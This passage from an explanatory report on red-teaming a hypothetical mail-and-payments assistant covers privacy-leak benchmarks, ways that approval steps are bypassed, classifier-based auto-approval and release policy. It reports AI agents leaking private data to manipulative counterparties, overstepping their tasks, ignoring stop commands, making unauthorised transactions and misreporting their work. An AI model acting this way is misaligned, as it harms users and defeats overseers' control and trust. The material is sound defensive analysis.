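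The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2009 book, explains what went wrong. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but if the patient's employer finds out, the information has left the setting in which the patient shared it. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on who sends what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. A permission usually covers only part of this, such as whether Porter may read the calendar or write to the sister.

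A disclosure can break these norms even when users choose to share something. Muse let people create a page from a conversation and send someone the link. The page's web address included the conversation's title, and public records of internet addresses preserved the address where anyone could search for it. The security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 such addresses with a single query, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*. Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages, which included a loan application and a bank's fraud alert. Meta suspended the feature in October. The users had agreed to share with anyone who had the link, but they probably assumed that only the person they sent it to would have it.

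*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests how well assistants respect such norms when they negotiate with another company's agent. The assistant has a user's emails, finances, medical history and calendar, and must complete a task such as arranging insurance. The other agent offers genuine options but also tries to extract private facts or get the assistant to do something the user didn't ask for. It gives a plausible reason for each request and gives up after a few turns if the assistant resists.

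The benchmark covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each. Of its 864 attacks, 611 seek private data and 253 seek an unwanted action, such as cancelling an appointment or buying an expensive extra. The researchers sort the private data by how it relates to the task. A tester could apply the same three groups to Porter when it asks for home insurance quotes:

| Group | Fact in the test mailbox | What the insurer may learn |
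|---|---|---|
| Related and useful | An itemised list of jewellery with prices | The total value, as a range |
| Related but private | The dates of last year's holidays | Nothing |
| Unrelated | A reference from the user's employer | Nothing |

Useful facts are the hardest to protect because the assistant can't withhold them altogether and has to decide how much detail to give. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private detail in 94% of attacks on useful data, 83% of attacks on related but private data, and 58% of attacks on unrelated data.

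The published travel-task results cover all seven models. The researchers counted a leak if specific private text they had marked in advance reached the other agent. "Plan completed" is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant finished during the privacy tests.

| Model | Private data leaked | Unwanted action | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
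| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Sonnet 4 almost never took an unwanted action on the travel tasks, but it leaked private data in more than half of the attacks, so testing only its actions would have made it look safe.

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, and see a fundamental tension between privacy and good service. The table supports this only loosely. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked about half as often as o3-mini and completed more of the plan, and Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much as GPT-5 with far fewer leaks. The weaker models may also have leaked less partly because they did less of the task.

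Instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to first consider whether the task required a piece of information reduced its leak rate from 67.2% to 43.5%. The same instruction reduced Flash's leak rate from 27.6% to 16.7%.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The users and their data are invented, and the assistant cannot check the other agent's claims or ask its user. The scoring seems sound, at least for privacy, because a researcher checked 80 of the privacy verdicts by hand and found no errors. When a different model judged the same conversations, GPT-5's leak rate was 81.6%, still the highest.

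Porter would probably do badly on such a test, because the insurer, like the stranger asking about the bicycle, becomes a known contact after one approved message. Porter's maker could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the mailbox and draw up a short list of facts for the insurer, such as a range for the value of the contents, and the user would correct it. The second would negotiate with only that list. If the insurer asked for something else, Porter would have to go back to the user, which is slower, but the user is best placed to judge whether the insurer should know.

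The tester can score the new design by running the same negotiation with an honest insurer and with an inquisitive one, and counting the leaks and the quotes obtained. The test should also include a few ordinary exchanges, such as the sister's question about Thursday, which Porter passes if it tells her that he is busy.

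## Testing the approval step

Many of the repairs suggested for Porter end by asking its user to approve an action, so they depend on the quality of that approval. In the water bill case, the user approved a request and still paid a stranger, so a tester has to check more than whether Porter asked for approval.

### What makes an approval valid

Payment law already covers part of this question. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the British version of the European rules, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authorisation code be specific to both. For several payments at once, guidance from the European Banking Authority (EBA) cites a rule that the approval must be specific to the total and to each payee. That rule would apply when Porter's user says "pay the usual bills" and taps once to approve.

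In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is bound to exactly the action that runs.

The table breaks this down into six requirements and gives a test for each, using a £60 water bill. The stand-in for the bank records every payment it receives.

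| Requirement | Test | Pass | Fail | Kind of bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval comes before the effect | Leave the request unanswered until it expires | The stand-in records no payment | It records one before any answer | Request after the effect |
| The request shows the real action and target | Compare the screen with what the stand-in receives | Payee, account number, amount and reference match | A detail is missing or different | Misleading request |
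| The authorised person gives it | The scripted model, a correspondent and a second test user each try to answer | Only the account's owner can answer | The payment goes out on someone else's word | Approval not given by the user |
| It covers only that action | Approve the bill, then submit it again, followed by a different bill | Porter asks each time | A later payment goes out without a new request | Approval reused for something else |
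| It lapses if the action changes | Change the amount after approval but before payment | The payment service refuses, and Porter asks again | The new amount goes out under the old approval | Approval reused for something else |
| The harness asks for every consequential action | Request a payment by every route, including a skill and an unattended session | Each route leads to a request | One route pays without asking | No request |

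As in the permission tests, a script replaces the model, so most of these tests need only one run. The test that changes the amount needs several runs at different moments, because a flaw may exist for only a fraction of a second.

Porter should pass the first and last tests for payments, because its separate payment service won't pay without its own record of the user's approval. It fails the second test because the screen omits the account number and the reference. The other three results are unclear because Porter's specification doesn't cover whether the approval record includes the amount and account, whether one record can be used twice, or whether the user's answer reaches the payment service through the machine where skills run.

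Kodathala and colleagues add two requirements that a test with a single payment would miss. An outsider should be able to verify afterwards what the user approved, which would help in a dispute with the bank. And the assistant shouldn't be able to win approval by asking repeatedly. When they audited ten products for running agents, they found no approval record that an outsider could verify. They could measure repeated requests in seven products, and none of them limited those requests within a run. Porter's tester can have the script propose 50 payments in a row and see whether the harness stops it.

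### Reported cases

Each kind of bypass has a public example or something close to it:

- **No request.** In July 2026 Anthropic fixed a way around Claude Code's consent dialog for remotely managed settings, according to Vibe Coding Weekly.
- **Misleading request.** The security firm Checkmarx found that approval requests in Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat could misdescribe an action, which neither company treated as a vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*.
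- **Request after the effect.** Manus came close to this before its repair, when it warned its user only after it had run a stranger's code.
- **Approval reused for something else.** Kodathala and colleagues found that one agent framework could still run something other than the approved action in versions outside the published list of affected ones.
- **Approval not given by the user.** In a red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues describe, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and accepted it from the person requesting the reset, who was not its owner.

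The framework case is a good reason to rerun all six tests after an update, even if the maker's notes list the flaw as fixed.

To tell the kinds of approval failure apart, the judge needs logs of when the request appeared, what it showed, who answered it, when the action took effect, and what the outside service received. If the harness doesn't record what the screen showed, the judge can't tell whether the request was misleading or the user was careless.

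### Failures that are not bypasses

Suppose the repaired screen shows the stranger's account number with a warning that the number has changed, and the user taps "approve" out of habit. The money goes to the stranger even though the approval meets all six requirements. To address this failure, the maker has to look at how many requests users see and how easy they are to read. In the scoring formula given earlier, this failure belongs under h, the share of requests that users grant, while a bypass belongs under b.

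An assistant may also act without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. If only an instruction to the model requires confirmation, nothing enforces it, so there is no approval step to bypass.

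Porter would have the same problem if its user typed "check with me before you write to my sister." The harness doesn't enforce this instruction because her address is known. The tester can confirm this by having the script send her a message. If the message goes out every time, the control is missing, and the fix is to let users turn such instructions into rules that the harness applies. If the harness stops the script's message but let Porter's through, the tester has found a bypass.

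The bicycle leak is a third case because Porter's rules never required approval for it, so there was nothing to bypass. The report should include all of these failures under separate headings because different people will have to fix them.

### How carefully people read requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would also accept. A more telling comparison is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

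*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader might have approved it. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they monitored agents with the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and their time and fatigue.

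Researchers have to plant a bad request to learn whether people would notice it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

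The testers were probably less careful because none of their own files or money were at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual review with its own product. Even so, manual approval would look like strong protection only if the result were wrong by a very wide margin.

Yan's 113 participants were more like Porter's users, because the study excluded people who work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through an invented day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

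| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the participant if the model was unsure | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants' own rules gave the weakest protection because they left most decisions to be made later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants who saw every action approved 40% of the same seven unrequested actions. Yan doesn't establish why, and part of the group that wrote rules was recruited later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically reliable difference was between the group that wrote rules and the group that saw every action. Still, a product that lets people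 write their own rules, as Dots does, shouldn't assume that the rules make them safer.

The design of the approval request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. In one scenario, the user allows an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, and the assistant asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

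| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

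Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence could be due to chance, since the interval around the adjusted difference included zero. Participants also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one unsafe request among hundreds of legitimate ones will probably do worse.

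Makers can also have the agent ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. A sandbox is a closed-off area where the agent may act freely, asking only when it needs something outside. With fewer requests, people might read each one more carefully, but in Anthropic's later study most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

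A sandbox would help contain Porter's skill code. It wouldn't reduce payment requests, because every payment affects something outside.

Porter's team needs real users, not scripted ones, to learn any of this. After the main exercise, the team could ask a few dozen people from outside the company to run errands with Porter in test accounts for a week. It would tell them the study is about how they use the product, change the account number on one payment request near the beginning or end of the week, and count how many people refuse the payment. It would also need to count refusals of genuine changes, because otherwise a screen that frightened people into refusing every change would score best.

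### Automatic approval

The simplest form of automatic approval is a rule. Porter's payment service could pay without asking when the user has already approved the same payee and account number and the amount is below £100. Persuasive wording in a hostile email has no effect on such a rule, but the rule covers only the cases its writer anticipated.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that rules make the final decision on how risky an action is. A language model that reads the same hostile text as the assistant may be misled into rating the action as harmless. AWS also advises limiting any standing approval to a specific command, resource or pattern of details, making it revocable, and never approving a whole type of operation in advance. If nobody answers a request in time, it is usually safest to block the action.

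A classifier, usually another language model, judges each action as it comes up. Anthropic calls its version for Claude Code auto mode. It works in three steps:

1. The harness allows tools that only read, along with anything the user's narrower rules permit.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse.
3. The classifier judges everything else. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one with written reasoning looks again at whatever the quick check flagged.

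The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes the main model's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text.

This protection has a drawback for Porter. Suppose the user asks Porter to pay the water bill, and Porter proposes a payment to the stranger's account. The classifier would receive a request to pay the water company and a payment in the company's name, but no information about where the account number came from. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. A simple rule that compares the account number with the one on the last bill would work better here.

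OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an approval step called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges only the actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 720 of 10,000 actions reach the reviewer, which refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three. Overall, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

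Most tests of the approval step are run by the assistants' own makers. One exception is an independent stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises.

| Approver and test | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's normal work | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
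| Auto mode, 52 real actions that overstepped the request | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, the dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | – | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after repairs | 12%, then 7% | – | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% | – | Machine Heart |
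| Auto-review, real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | – | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – | Trębacz and colleagues |

The miss rates range from under 1% to 81%, so users learn very little from a maker who quotes only one of them. The 17% comes from about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 81% covers the whole permission system, and many of those misses were file edits that never reach the classifier. The 0.7% for Auto-review covers only some kinds of attack. The miss rate rises to 9.8% when deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

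Anthropic found that when the classifier misses something, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The instruction "Answer what is urgent" could easily cause this mistake, because it could be read as authorising almost any reply.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded in 720 attempts against three Claude models using auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so it had almost nothing to prevent. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If the repeats add little information, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4%. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what an automatic approver adds, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

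### The July 2026 criticism

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic modes could be misled into running harmful code while checking someone else's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, they blame the design, because when an AI agent decides for itself what is safe, an attacker only has to convince the agent.

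They contacted both companies, but the article quotes no reply from either. Both had already conceded part of the point in their own documents. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April that red-teamers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security. Anthropic had written that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

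A month after the criticism, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, arguing that auto mode does better than the average person clicking through approval requests. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed that an agent can't reliably separate instructions from other text, but disputed that this rules out using AI for defensive security. He blamed setups that give one process untrusted data, the power to run commands, and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard.

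The AI Now researchers and Anthropic may both be right, because they are considering different attackers. A classifier can catch more dangerous commands than a tired user does and still fail against someone who has studied it. Porter's maker could add a classifier to actions that currently need no approval, such as mail to known addresses, where it wouldn't replace a user's decision, but it shouldn't let a classifier approve payments to a new account number.

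### Repairing the approval step

A repaired payment would go through five steps:

1. Porter's model proposes paying the water company. Its part ends there.
2. The payment service works out the real target. It looks up the account number, compares it with the last one the user paid, and writes a complete record with the payee, account number, amount and reference.
3. The service calculates a digest of the record, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
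4. The user's phone displays the record, including any change of account. The user's approval applies to that digest and no other.
5. The service checks that the approval came from the user's phone, hasn't expired and hasn't been used before. It then pays what the record says and ignores any later version from Porter.

Kodathala and colleagues built such a system and compared it with weaker designs, using scripted attacks and cases from AgentDojo. Four of their attacks act after the user has approved a request. These succeeded every time when the approval identified only a session or a run, but never against the full design. The researchers also proved the full design's main properties mathematically, assuming that the user decides from the trusted details, only the user can register the phone, and the page displaying the request behaves as designed.

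Binding the approval doesn't help if the request describes the action falsely, so the harness has to write the request from its own data. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the assistant described its action falsely, but only 3% of the time when the request was built from the real action and the approver compared it with the task. The screen still showed the assistant's explanation in a box marked untrusted, and an approver who believed it did no better than before. Removing the explanation reduced that approver's failures to 5%, so Porter's payment screen should leave out the model's explanation.

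The approvers in these experiments were simulations, so the percentages don't predict how people would behave. Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when they read the assistant's description and 98% when they read the real details. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

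In one comparison, 20% of attacks got through when the approval step showed only the payee and amount, the minimum that payment law requires, and 6% got through when it showed the full details.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments, but the researchers never simulated an attacker who controlled the display on the agent's own machine. The break-in at Muse gave intruders full control of such a machine, so Porter's maker should keep the approval records and the screen where the user answers out of reach of the model and skills.

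Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that binding stopped approvals from carrying over to another agent or session, but did not stop approved actions from having wider effects than the user had seen. Repeated approval requests still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against Kodathala and colleagues' full design, in tests with a simulated person who grew tired. Their system already capped pending requests and locked out an assistant after three refusals, so Porter's maker may need stricter limits.

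An approval request can also describe an action accurately but omit what led to it. When Porter put a medical treatment in the reference for a collection agency, showing the reference would have helped only if the user noticed the treatment. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which earlier material went into each file or message. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions reduced one agent's unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. With a similar monitor, Porter's screen could show the user that the reference contains information from a clinic's letter.

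### Missed actions and excessive requests

Even a perfect approval request is useless if the harness doesn't make it when it's needed. Weng (2026) measured this problem in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, using a prototype that examines an agent's commands before they run. The prototype translates each command into plain facts, such as "deletes files" or "sends data to this address". If it can't determine what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable and asks the user. Commands from familiar programs on a trust list run without a request unless the prototype detects something dangerous.

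Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues. One documents ways to misuse ordinary programs, and the other gives examples of normal use.

| Catalogue | Commands | Went through without a request | Marked uninspectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,330 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Normal use | 28,798 | 4.1% | 87.0% |

Every missed misuse went through a program on the trust list. Shortening the list would catch more misuse, but it would also produce more requests about harmless commands. Most of the uninspectable commands in normal use got that label only because their program wasn't on the list. Better analysis can somewhat reduce both missed misuse and unnecessary requests, and one round of changes had already reduced missed misuse from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that a checker can't avoid this trade-off if it looks only at commands as they leave the agent.

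The 87.0% probably overstates how often a real user would see a request. The catalogue gives a rare program the same weight as one used every day, and a fairly short trust list might cover most of what a person runs in a normal week. The 10.0% may be too optimistic, because the prototype assumes that every command passes through it and that nobody can tamper with the screen. Weng specified both protections but did not build them.

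This problem is largely absent from Porter's payments. A payment has only a few fields, and the service can read them all, so it can request approval for every new account number without guessing what the action does. Skill code isn't limited to a few readable fields, and a user who saw a request for every command the service couldn't inspect would soon approve them all. For skills, the isolation described earlier would help more than further requests.

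## Whether an approval bypass should block a release

On day 9 of the exercise, the lead gives Porter's maker a report and a repair list. Some repairs will take an afternoon and others a month, and the maker has already announced a launch date. It must decide which items are release-blocking findings, meaning those it must fix or contain before the product ships. An approval bypass is an obvious candidate because it lets a consequential action take effect without the approval the maker promised its users.

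### The case for blocking and the objections to it

The case rests on three premises:

- The maker offers approval as the safeguard for consequential actions.
- A bypass removes that safeguard for exactly those actions.
- Users cannot tell that the safeguard has gone.

If all of these conditions hold, the product should not ship with the affected action enabled. Porter with a flaw in its payment approvals, for example, could still launch as an assistant that reads mail and drafts replies but cannot pay bills.

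Approval is clearly the safeguard in Porter's case. Porter must ask before every payment, and users who connect a bank account presumably rely on that. A critic could agree but argue that a bypass doesn't leave users unprotected, because other protections may contain the harm. The bank might hold an unusual payment, or the payment service might limit how much can be sent to a new account in one day.

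The maker has to show that such a layer works and doesn't fail along with the approval step. Several of Muse's protections failed together once intruders controlled the machine they shared. The team also has to test the layer with the approval step switched off to measure how many wrong payments it lets through on its own, because it may stop most of them but not all.

Whether users can detect the loss depends mostly on timing. Someone whose bank sends an alert within a minute may be able to stop a wrong payment, but the victims of the water bill and bicycle attacks would learn of the harm weeks later or never. A misleading approval request is particularly hard to notice because the user sees the usual screen and thinks the safeguard worked.

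The argument for blocking a release concerns only bypasses that the maker knows about. The maker can repair these or switch off the action, and an outsider may find them too. Requiring a product to have no bypasses at all would ask too much, even if the argument's premises hold, because researchers keep finding them and the product would never ship.

A rule that blocks a release over known bypasses gives teams a reason not to look for them. A maker worried about its launch date could shorten the exercise or hire less aggressive testers. It helps to fix the scope and number of attempts before testing starts, and to report which attacks were not tried.

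Delaying a release also has drawbacks. People waiting for Porter keep using something else, perhaps a less careful assistant. Delay does the most harm when the release contains other repairs. Suppose a new version of Porter stops skill code from stealing the mailbox but introduces a rare payment flaw. Holding it back would leave current users with the worse problem, so the maker should compare the new version with the one people are running now. Often the maker can avoid the choice by shipping the new version with payments turned off.

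Finally, users accept some risk when they give an assistant access to their mail, but only the risks they know about. They accept the risk of an unapproved payment if they turn payments on after reading that Porter occasionally pays without asking, but not if they read that it always asks. The mailbox also contains letters from friends and relatives, who have not agreed to any of these risks.

The case for blocking a release is strong when an approval bypass lets a stranger cause serious, irreversible harm. When the harm would be smaller or reversible, blocking is still the default, but evidence about containment or the harm caused by delay can justify releasing.

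### Four release policies

| Policy | What speaks for it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: block on any reproducible bypass | Simple, and hard to bend under pressure | Treats a duplicate £2 payment like a stolen mailbox; may miss rare flaws |
| Severity rule: block only if the harm is bad enough | Puts the repair effort where the harm is | Someone has to grade the harm, often the people who want to launch |
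| Restricted launch: switch off the action or limit who gets it | Keeps most of the product available | Limited access still exposes the people who have it |
| User-responsibility rule: an approved action is the user's own | Respects people who understand the tool | Assumes that the request told the truth, or that there was one |

A maker can combine these policies, for example by using the severity rule to decide which findings need action and restricting the launch in response. Unlike the others, the user-responsibility rule can remove a finding from the list before anyone grades it.

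### The GhostApproval dispute

In the first half of 2026, several companies responded very differently to reports of the same kind of flaw, which became public in July. *GhostApproval*, from the security firm Wiz, describes six coding assistants that could change a sensitive file outside the project the user had opened. In each case, what looked like an ordinary project file was a link to another file, and the assistant followed it. Wiz found that the approval step failed in several ways.

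| Product | What went wrong with approval | Response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The request named the harmless-looking file | Rejected the report; pointed to an existing warning |
| Cursor | The request showed the link, not its target | Fixed after 98 days |
| Antigravity (Google) | The request showed the link, not its target | Fixed after 85 days |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | The assistant changed the file, then offered an undo | Fixed after 83 days |
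| Windsurf | The assistant changed the file before the accept and reject buttons appeared | Acknowledged the report |
| Augment | The assistant made no request | Acknowledged the report |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the sensitive file, but the approval request did not mention it. A tester can catch this by comparing the file named in the request with the file that changed. Wiz recommends that the software work out the real target before asking for approval, warn if the target lies outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

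Anthropic applied the user-responsibility rule, replying that the case "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had chosen to trust the project folder and then approved the edit. Wiz answers that consent needs accurate information, so a person who sees the wrong file name cannot make a meaningful decision.

On 7 July Anthropic added that, after an internal review, it had introduced a warning about such links on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version of Claude Code as affected, so the warning may not have covered what Wiz tested, or one of the accounts may be mistaken. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* repeats Anthropic's account without resolving the difference. Anthropic and Wiz agree that current versions warn the user.

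Anthropic's two replies also support different conclusions. The warning was optional if users are responsible for what they approve. But if the warning was necessary for security, an approval request without it was deficient, regardless of the threat model.

Wiz has a stake in this question. Google, which owns Wiz, makes one of the products that were fixed, and Wiz sells software that detects this attack. But AWS and Cursor also treated the flaw as a vulnerability, and Cursor listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* says the industry has yet to settle who should guard against a deceptive project.

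The case for blocking a release seems clearer for a personal assistant. A programmer can, at least in principle, inspect a project before trusting it, but Porter's user can't inspect next week's mail, so connecting a mailbox can't count as trusting everything strangers will send to it. The previous section's test for a valid approval also requires the screen to show the real target. A maker that wants to exclude some attacks from its threat model should publish the exclusion before testers report one of them.

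None of this is a precedent for blocking a release. The products were already in use, and Wiz's timeline lists no company that switched off file editing during the roughly three months it took to release a fix. After release, a bypass becomes one of many problems to fix, which is a reason to be stricter before launch.

### OpenAI's two decisions in September

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The next day it launched Dots, an assistant with weaknesses the company knew about.

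OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model sometimes continued a task without asking permission. Digital Trends reports that it also turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

This resembles a bypass in that the user loses control over an action, but a bypass is a failure of the approval step, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed to ask or to stay within its task. If Porter ran on that model, its payment service would still refuse to pay without a record of the user's approval. The model's overreach would do damage where no software enforced a limit, such as when sending mail to known addresses.

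An engineer can fix a bypass in code and check the repair by rerunning the same scripted test, whereas changing a model's habits takes more training and lowers the rate of bad behaviour in the situations tested. A bypass would be worse if the assistant also reported its actions dishonestly, because users who can't see the logs depend on it to tell them what it did.

OpenAI also had to weigh caution against usefulness. In Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company must balance keeping a model in scope against "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but delaying it had little effect on users because they still had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one difficult test, while GPT-5.6 Sol without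 production safeguards did so in 48% of cases. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem much milder, but it published no threshold that the model had to meet, so outsiders can't check this.

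OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains more of the reasoning behind the decision to launch Dots. In one automated test, Dots received 16,600 hostile emails among harmless ones and carried out none of the attacks. Human red-teamers, however, found problems with how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed Dots' instructions on when to ask, retested some of the scenarios, and launched while still working on "known vulnerabilities". It argued that the attacks needed a lot of preparation, depended on very permissive prompts or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

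Those reasons concern how hard the attacks are to carry out. The published summary doesn't describe how much harm the remaining attacks could do or whether that harm is reversible, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI followed a severity rule for them. Permissive prompts are also common enough that OpenAI advises users against them.

OpenAI does grade harm elsewhere in the document. When Dots worked through a series of related tasks, 8.6% of runs went beyond the intended scope with five tasks in between, and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate, meaning a reasonable user might not strongly object, and found no severe ones. It went ahead with the launch, so it accepts moderate violations at a fairly high rate.

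Whether a model asks for approval is separate from whether its harness enforces it. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without written instructions about when to ask, and in 4.3% with them. A strict rule that counted these cases would have prevented OpenAI from shipping the model with purchases enabled. But instructions to a model don't enforce approval, so a better test for a finished assistant is whether its harness lets any unauthorised purchase through.

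### Limited releases

Anthropic's browser agent is an early example of a restricted launch. When Anthropic opened the preview of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it admitted only 1,000 subscribers, blocked some kinds of website, such as financial services, and had the agent ask before purchases. Anthropic reported that its safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, but it did not treat that as low enough for a general release. By the end of 2025 it had opened the extension to all paying subscribers, and its browser results for later models, given in an earlier section, are far better.

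The preview blocked banking sites, which protected every user by removing some actions, and admitted only 1,000 people, which reduced the number exposed. The cap on admission did not lower the risk for those inside the preview, though they at least knew that they were testing something.

Companies also restrict access because of what users might do with a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra in September over hacking concerns, and Kobie notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. Vetting customers makes sense when the customer might be the attacker, but it doesn't address Porter's approval flaws, where the attacker is a stranger who writes to an approved customer.

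### What the rules require

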